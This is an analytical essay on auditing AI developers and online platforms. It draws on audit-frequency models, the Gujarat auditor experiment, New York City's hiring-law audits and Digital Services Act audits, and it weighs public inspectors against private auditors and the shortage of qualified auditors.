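In the basic model, the developer doesn't know how many inspections to expect, so the auditor's choice can't influence how well the developer deletes data. The auditor can only choose the number of inspections that brings in the most fine revenue after costs, given how well it expects the developer to delete data.

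If the auditor announces the number in advance and sticks to it, the developer can adjust. Lin and colleagues prove that this always leaves the auditor, who values both surplus and thorough deletion, better off overall. In their simulation, the developer also did better, by up to 41%.

Announcing the number of inspections in advance can benefit both the auditor and the developer while harming the public. An auditor that cares enough about surplus will announce fewer inspections than it would otherwise have run, and the developer will delete less thoroughly. The case for announcing is therefore strong only if the auditor gives enough weight to compliance. The auditor can promise eight inspections a year without revealing when they will take place or which deleted records they will test, so its queries still protect against a developer that prepares special answers.

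#### What the model assumes

The inspections are unlikely to be independent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that several tests of the same model can share a weakness and miss the same trace. If eight inspections provide only as much information as three independent ones, the chance of detection at an ε of 0.5 falls from 98% to 78%.

The zero-tolerance rule causes a more serious problem. If each inspection has a 5% false-alarm rate, an audit with 7.8 inspections would fail a developer that had deleted everything about a third of the time. The basic calculation treats false alarms as negligible and counts any trace as a violation, even if the deletion meets the required standard. The simulation sets that standard at an ε of 0.1, and a developer that met it exactly would still have a 54% chance of a fine after 7.8 inspections. A real auditor would need a test that separates permitted traces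 from forbidden ones, which would require more data.

It is also doubtful that the auditor has an interest in fines, since a hired auditor on a fixed fee gains nothing when a regulator fines the client. If the auditor in the basic model had to pay for inspections but got no credit for fines, it would do best to make no inspections, however high the fine. This is a good argument for a law that sets a minimum amount of work, since the auditor may have no incentive to do any.

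The formula for m also requires the auditor to know ε, which is what the inspections are meant to investigate. In the full model, the auditor derives ε from the developer's incentives, using details of how deletion affects accuracy. Lin and colleagues fitted these details to a model with 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 images. Nobody has comparable figures for a frontier language model, so the formula is more useful for showing the direction of each quantity's effect than for setting the number of inspections.

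### A fixed budget or a cost per audit

A regulator that oversees many developers may have a budget for a fixed number of audits, or it may be able to buy more as needed. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) show in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that these two arrangements can lead to very different behavior. They study people who claim benefits, for example from an American program open only to applicants with less than $2,000 in assets, but the same reasoning applies to companies that claim to meet a standard.

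Suppose 100 developers can claim to meet a security standard, but only 10 of them meet it. Certification is worth $2 million to each developer, and a false claim costs $10 million if an audit exposes it. If audits always expose false claims, making one loses money on average once the chance of an audit is above 20%.

With a fixed budget of 10 audits, either of two situations can persist, depending on what developers expect one another to do. If only the 10 honest developers make a claim, the regulator can audit them all, and nobody else has a reason to make one. If all 100 developers make a claim, each has a 10% chance of being audited, so the expected penalty for lying is $1 million and lying is profitable.

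Das and colleagues prove that when a regulator can do fewer than a threshold number of audits, 20 in this case, universal lying can persist under any audit policy. Above the threshold, the regulator can prevent this by concentrating its audits on the most valuable claims when too many people make them. The threshold falls as penalties rise, and would be 10 audits if the penalty for a false claim were $20 million.

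Now suppose the regulator can pay $500,000 for each extra audit and commits to auditing 21% of claims, however many it receives. No developer gains by lying, so only 10 make a claim, and the regulator runs about two audits for roughly $1 million. If all 100 developers made a claim, the audits would cost $10.5 million, but the commitment leaves the other 90 with no reason to make one. A regulator should therefore commit to an audit rate instead of a fixed number of audits, and keep enough money in reserve to make that commitment believable. The reserve will mostly go unspent, which could make it a tempting target for budget cuts.

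Some of the paper's other results fit AI less well. When most applicants belong in the top category, the best policy can be to let the others claim it too, because catching them would cost more than their false claims do. That may be right for small benefit payments, but it would be a bad rule for safety standards if a single false claim could lead to a disaster.

The theory also assumes so many applicants that no single one affects the totals, whereas one frontier developer can make up a large share of its industry. And it assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim. If audits expose only 80% of false claims, the necessary audit rate in the example rises from 20% to 25%.

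### Cheap continuous checks and targeted audits

If a developer loosens a safety filter a month after a yearly audit, customers could use the weaker version for 11 months before an outside auditor checks it. Marino and Lane argue that AI systems change too fast and have too many parts for people to check by hand, and that software will have to monitor compliance continuously.

One approach divides the work between two programs. An "Inspector" checks the system against the rules and reports which rule the system breaks and where. A "Mechanic" then repairs the fault, for example by filtering a data set or retraining a model, and calls the Inspector again. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no violation.

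The Inspector needs complete and current information from a source it can trust. Marino and Lane warn that information even a fraction of a second old increases the risk of error. That seems too strict for most criteria, since things like security policies don't change from second to second. Trust is a bigger problem, because the data may come from outside suppliers or from the developer under audit, and Marino and Lane describe confirming it remotely as an open problem. They present a research plan rather than a working system.

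Software can already do some narrower jobs, such as comparing an access log with written approvals every night, checking the hash of the model in use, or running a fixed set of prompts on each new version. These checks reveal little about people's conduct, so they are most useful for deciding where an auditor should look.

Suppose a regulator oversees 20 developers, four of which are breaking a rule. An automated check flags 70% of violators and 10% of compliant developers, which comes to between four and five developers on average. The regulator then does a deep audit of each flagged developer, which detects a violation 80% of the time when there is one. The table compares this approach with auditing the same number of developers at random, assuming a $10 million penalty.

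| How the regulator chooses | Average number of deep audits | Chance of catching a violator | Expected penalty for a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 | 18% | $1.8 million |
| Flagged companies only | 4.4 | 56% | $5.6 million |

At $500,000 per audit, either approach costs $2.2 million plus the price of running the checks. But a developer that saves $2 million by breaking the rule has a reason to comply only if the regulator uses the flags to decide which developers to audit.

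The advantage disappears if developers learn to avoid the flags. If the check flagged violators no more often than compliant developers, the chance of catching a violator would fall to 8%. The regulator can guard against this by also auditing a random one in six of the unflagged developers. This takes about three more audits and brings the chance back to 20%, just enough to cancel a $2 million saving.

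Because frequent checks produce false alarms, a flag should lead to questions, not directly to a fine.

### When developers work to the measure

Developers can pass a check without achieving the rule's purpose. In the example of restricted model weights, the criterion required prior approval for 99% of copies. A manager could meet it by approving every request within seconds. The resulting log would look better than one from a company whose approvers asked careful questions and sometimes took too long, even though the second company protected its weights better.

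Paperwork also takes time that staff could spend on safety. If a security team of 10 spends a fifth of its week preparing records for auditors, the company loses the work of two engineers. The records may be worth that time if someone reads them and they reveal serious faults.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer whose customers will buy its product only if it reaches a minimum level of openness to outside checks. The developer also decides how much to spend on reducing harm, which customers and regulators can't see as easily. In the model, the developer is only as open as customers require, and it spends on reducing harm only as much as the risk of a penalty makes worthwhile, which may be far less than would be best for society.

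Customers could monitor the product themselves, but monitoring is less useful when changing suppliers is expensive. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the developer does nothing. The developer reduces it to 37% when switching is very expensive and there are no independent audits, to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when strong independent audits are added as well. They chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, so only the direction of the effects carries over to real companies.

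In the model, audits help because they produce evidence the developer can't restrict. Audits limited to documents the developer selects would lack that advantage, however frequent they were. Burnat and Davidson also consider incident reports and liability for actual harm. Such liability doesn't depend on prior inspection, but it comes too late for harms that no payment can repair.

Automated repair could make the problem worse. A program that keeps altering a system until a check passes may fix the fault, or it may only make the check pass. The auditor can withhold some tests from the repair program and compare the results on the two sets. If the system passes 99% of the visible tests and 80% of the hidden ones, the repairs have probably fitted the system to the visible tests. To keep the tests hidden, the auditor has to write new ones for every later audit, which adds to the cost.

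## Who hires the auditor, and what required audits have produced

More frequent or thorough audits achieve little if the auditor is reluctant to report a failure. In New York City, in Illinois and under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports a client's failure may lose next year's contract, and a reputation for leniency may attract clients.

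Illinois forbids any fee that depends on the result, which stops a developer from paying extra for a pass. But the developer can still hire a different firm the following year. The threat of losing a client is stronger in a small market. A firm with 15 equally valuable clients loses about 7% of its income when one leaves, but a firm with three loses a third.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that this pressure matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

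### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

The rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip an auditor of its certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

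The experiment covered 473 factories. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, followed new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

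The other factories hired auditors as before. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of those factories too, without using the results to pay or judge the auditors.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

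Pollution from the factories also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

The experiment can't show how much each rule contributed, because the researchers introduced the rules together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no repeat checks, and an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency without random assignment.

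The new rules did not clearly increase the share of factories that submitted audits. In both groups, around 30% submitted none in a typical year, although some of those had closed or didn't qualify.

### How much of this applies to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in an AI audit. A second auditor can repeat some of the work, such as running a set of queries or comparing an access log with written approvals. A judgment about whether a safeguard was "appropriate" is much harder to check. Two honest auditors might disagree, and a bonus for accuracy would then reward the first auditor for guessing the second's opinion.

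Random checks also work better on auditors with many clients. If an auditor files false reports for 15 clients and each report has a 20% chance of a repeat check, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be checked. With two clients, the chance is 36%. A regulator of frontier AI should therefore repeat part of every audit.

Random assignment is harder to copy because few firms could audit a frontier developer, whereas 42 audit firms were working in the experiment's two regions in its first year. A developer could also reasonably object to an auditor who had just worked for a rival. A regulator could let the developer reject candidates with documented conflicts of interest, then choose the auditor from those who remain.

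The payment rule is easier to transfer. The European Commission already collects fees from large platforms to fund its supervision, and a regulator could pay auditors from a similar fund. But honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator often acted on evidence of violations. Such reports would have less effect on AI developers if penalties remained rare.

### New York City's hiring law

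New York's law has produced few public audits. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues found 19 in the law's first months, including five from software vendors that the law doesn't require to publish anything. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for everything published from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, containing 116 audits. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

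#### Violation or exemption?

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human judgment. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. The first bases 60% of each decision on the tool's score and 40% on an interview, and the second weighs them equally. Only the first needs an audit, as long as the second never lets the score overrule its recruiters.

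An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no tool, has a valid exemption, wrongly decided that it is exempt, commissioned an audit without posting it, or ignored the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so 2% isn't a compliance rate. Groves and colleagues refer to "extremely low compliance," which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

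A law could reveal the difference by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool and to explain any exemption it claims. The regulator could then check a random sample of the claimed exemptions.

#### What the published audits contained

The city set no minimum for the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-selected group. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied had at least one ratio below 0.8. An employer could publish such a result and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law.

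The results in *Null Compliance* are more favorable. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 ratios in its 13 reports were above 0.8. The samples differ, but the two findings are compatible, because the reports averaged about 30 ratios each and a report could easily include one low ratio even if most were above 0.8.

The ratios are often unreliable because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women, the actual ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 (if the tool selected none of them) to 1.2 (if it selected all of them).

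Gerchick and colleagues calculated this for every ratio where the audit disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but it still leaves many apparently good results in doubt.

Some audits had little connection to the employer that posted them. The rules let employers pool data, so an employer could rely on an audit containing few or none of its own applicants. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to share results from the same analyses. Sixteen percent of all the reports used test data instead of real applications. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results did not show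 how the tool treats applicants.

One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor reported a failure. This could be because the auditor was lenient or because clients dropped the tools that failed.

#### What the auditors described

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Many of them audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold advice on fixing the problems they found. Others thought an independent auditor shouldn't give such advice. Two of them declined to call themselves auditors and said broader services, such as help with data governance, were more lucrative than the audit. Another two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services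 to the companies they audit. In a few early cases, another department of the employer did the audit.

Getting data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law places duties on employers, but the vendors usually held the data, and some resisted sharing it. The city's guidance gave so much freedom in choosing data that one auditor said it would be easy to pick rows that gave "stellar results." Some auditors inferred race or sex from names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

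The interviewees reported some benefits. One said the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss responsible use. But none of the interviews showed that outcomes for job applicants had much influence on how auditors worked.

#### Weak enforcement

The city agency responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints to enforce it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

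The agency had also reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. Some of those might turn out not to be violations, but the agency hadn't consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

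The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* predicts stronger enforcement, though DCI sells audits under the law and stands to gain if enforcement increases.

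WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

European auditors have reported many more failures. In the first round, in 2024, all 19 audited services except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Gjorgjiev and colleagues. In the second round, 19 services received negative opinions.

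These numbers make the platforms look worse than the detailed results do, because a platform can fail one duty and meet most of the others. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that platforms met more than 85% of requirements on average in the first round. The table shows the share of each type of opinion, taken from Gjorgjiev and colleagues' article *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Compact, 2026).

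| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Platforms may have corrected their faults between the two rounds, but auditors may also have become more lenient. The figures come from KPMG, which is one of the main DSA auditors. The second round also included four platforms that hadn't published an audit before.

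The audits did identify specific failures. In the second round, KPMG found that auditors issued the most negative opinions on content moderation, especially on the rules for handling users' complaints and preventing misuse. A negative opinion should come with recommendations and a timeframe for carrying them out, as Google notes in its formal response to its second audit. The next auditor can then check whether the platform fixed the problem.

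#### How auditors tested recommender systems

Platforms that offer several ways of recommending content must let users choose between them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked this in four first-round reports.

| Platform | Auditor | What the auditor reported | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Recommendations changed after the user changed the options | Positive |
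| Facebook and Instagram | EY | The options existed and were easy to reach | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG | Not enough evidence that the options worked throughout the year's audit period | Negative |

Only TikTok received a negative conclusion, but this doesn't show that its options worked less well. KPMG treated missing evidence as a failure, as an auditor who presumes non-compliance should. The check EY described for Facebook and Instagram would have passed even a button that did nothing.

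Solarova and colleagues argue that auditors borrowed methods from financial auditing that mainly establish whether a control exists and works at the time of the audit. Such methods suit an accounting procedure that rarely changes better than a recommender system that keeps learning from new data. They also found weaknesses in how auditors checked protections for minors. To check the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, Meta's auditor accepted the ages that users had stated. YouTube's auditor reported sorting minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figure.

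Relying on a platform's own explanations is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

They recommend simulating users instead. For example, an auditor could adapt Cen and Shah's paired test by turning personalized recommendations off for one account in each pair. This would test what the option does, as well as whether it exists.

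The criticism has limits. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing. In its comparison for YouTube, EY also did more than check that a control existed. *From regulation to reality*, an earlier KPMG article in Compact, presents the first round more favorably, as evidence that platforms had done a great deal of work to comply but still had more to do.

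However, other reviews support the complaint about inconsistency. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* found that auditors and platforms defined key terms differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms were audited on the rules for disclosing influencer marketing. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the rules differently and tested compliance with varying rigor. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

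#### When a platform changes its auditor

KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because of a European Commission proceeding. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions even on matters the Commission was still investigating. X then hired a different auditor for the second round. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), AliExpress was the only other service to switch among the 19 with two rounds of reports.

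X may have switched auditors for price or expertise rather than to find a more lenient one, but other auditors can see that its previous auditor lost the client after a critical report. A regulator could reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient by requiring a platform to keep its auditor for a fixed term unless the regulator approves a change.

### Public inspectors or private auditors?

A government could avoid the conflict by sending its own inspectors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine mostly American auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and medical software. They divided each into three tasks: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

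Public bodies did more of this work in concentrated industries, and where potential harm to outsiders was severe, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and companies' claims were costly to verify. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge security evidence, and the government supervises the auditors.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies and private firms share the work of auditing advanced AI. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of security and governance, under public oversight. Public budgets and industry fees would fund the system.

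The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it, so aviation's use of government inspectors isn't evidence that private ones would do worse. Public inspectors can fail too. Gujarat introduced private audits because its High Court thought the state's own inspections weren't working, and New York's public agency missed most of the problems the Comptroller found.

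The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence for a mixed system in which private auditors do the work but the audited company neither chooses nor pays them. Groves and colleagues also suggest a body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that decides who may audit American public companies and investigates and fines those auditors. Such a body would not remove the conflict of interest by itself, since American companies still pay their auditors.

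### The shortage of auditors

All of these systems need qualified staff. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. By comparison, METR's team inside Anthropic has six people.

Existing audit markets are concentrated. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors under New York's law, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI) produced 56% of the reports. KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all the first-round work under the DSA. Few of these auditors have shown publicly that they can inspect a frontier model's activations or investigate a training run. Those tasks require very different skills from calculating selection rates or reviewing a complaints procedure.

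Auditors also have no agreed qualification. Those whom Groves and colleagues interviewed cited backgrounds in statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. New York's law requires auditors to be independent but does not require accreditation, so employers have little way to judge an auditor's competence.

Demand for auditors is about to rise, because six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and the Illinois audits start in 2028. If each audit takes ten specialists six months, auditing six companies every year would require 30 specialists, each working for two companies in turn. It would require 60 if confidentiality rules made specialists wait a year before joining a rival's audit. Strict independence rules therefore worsen the shortage in the short term.

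Stein and colleagues suggest that governments should fund training, and that auditors should specialize in one or two areas and develop their methods on open models. New auditors could then gain experience without waiting for a developer to grant them access.
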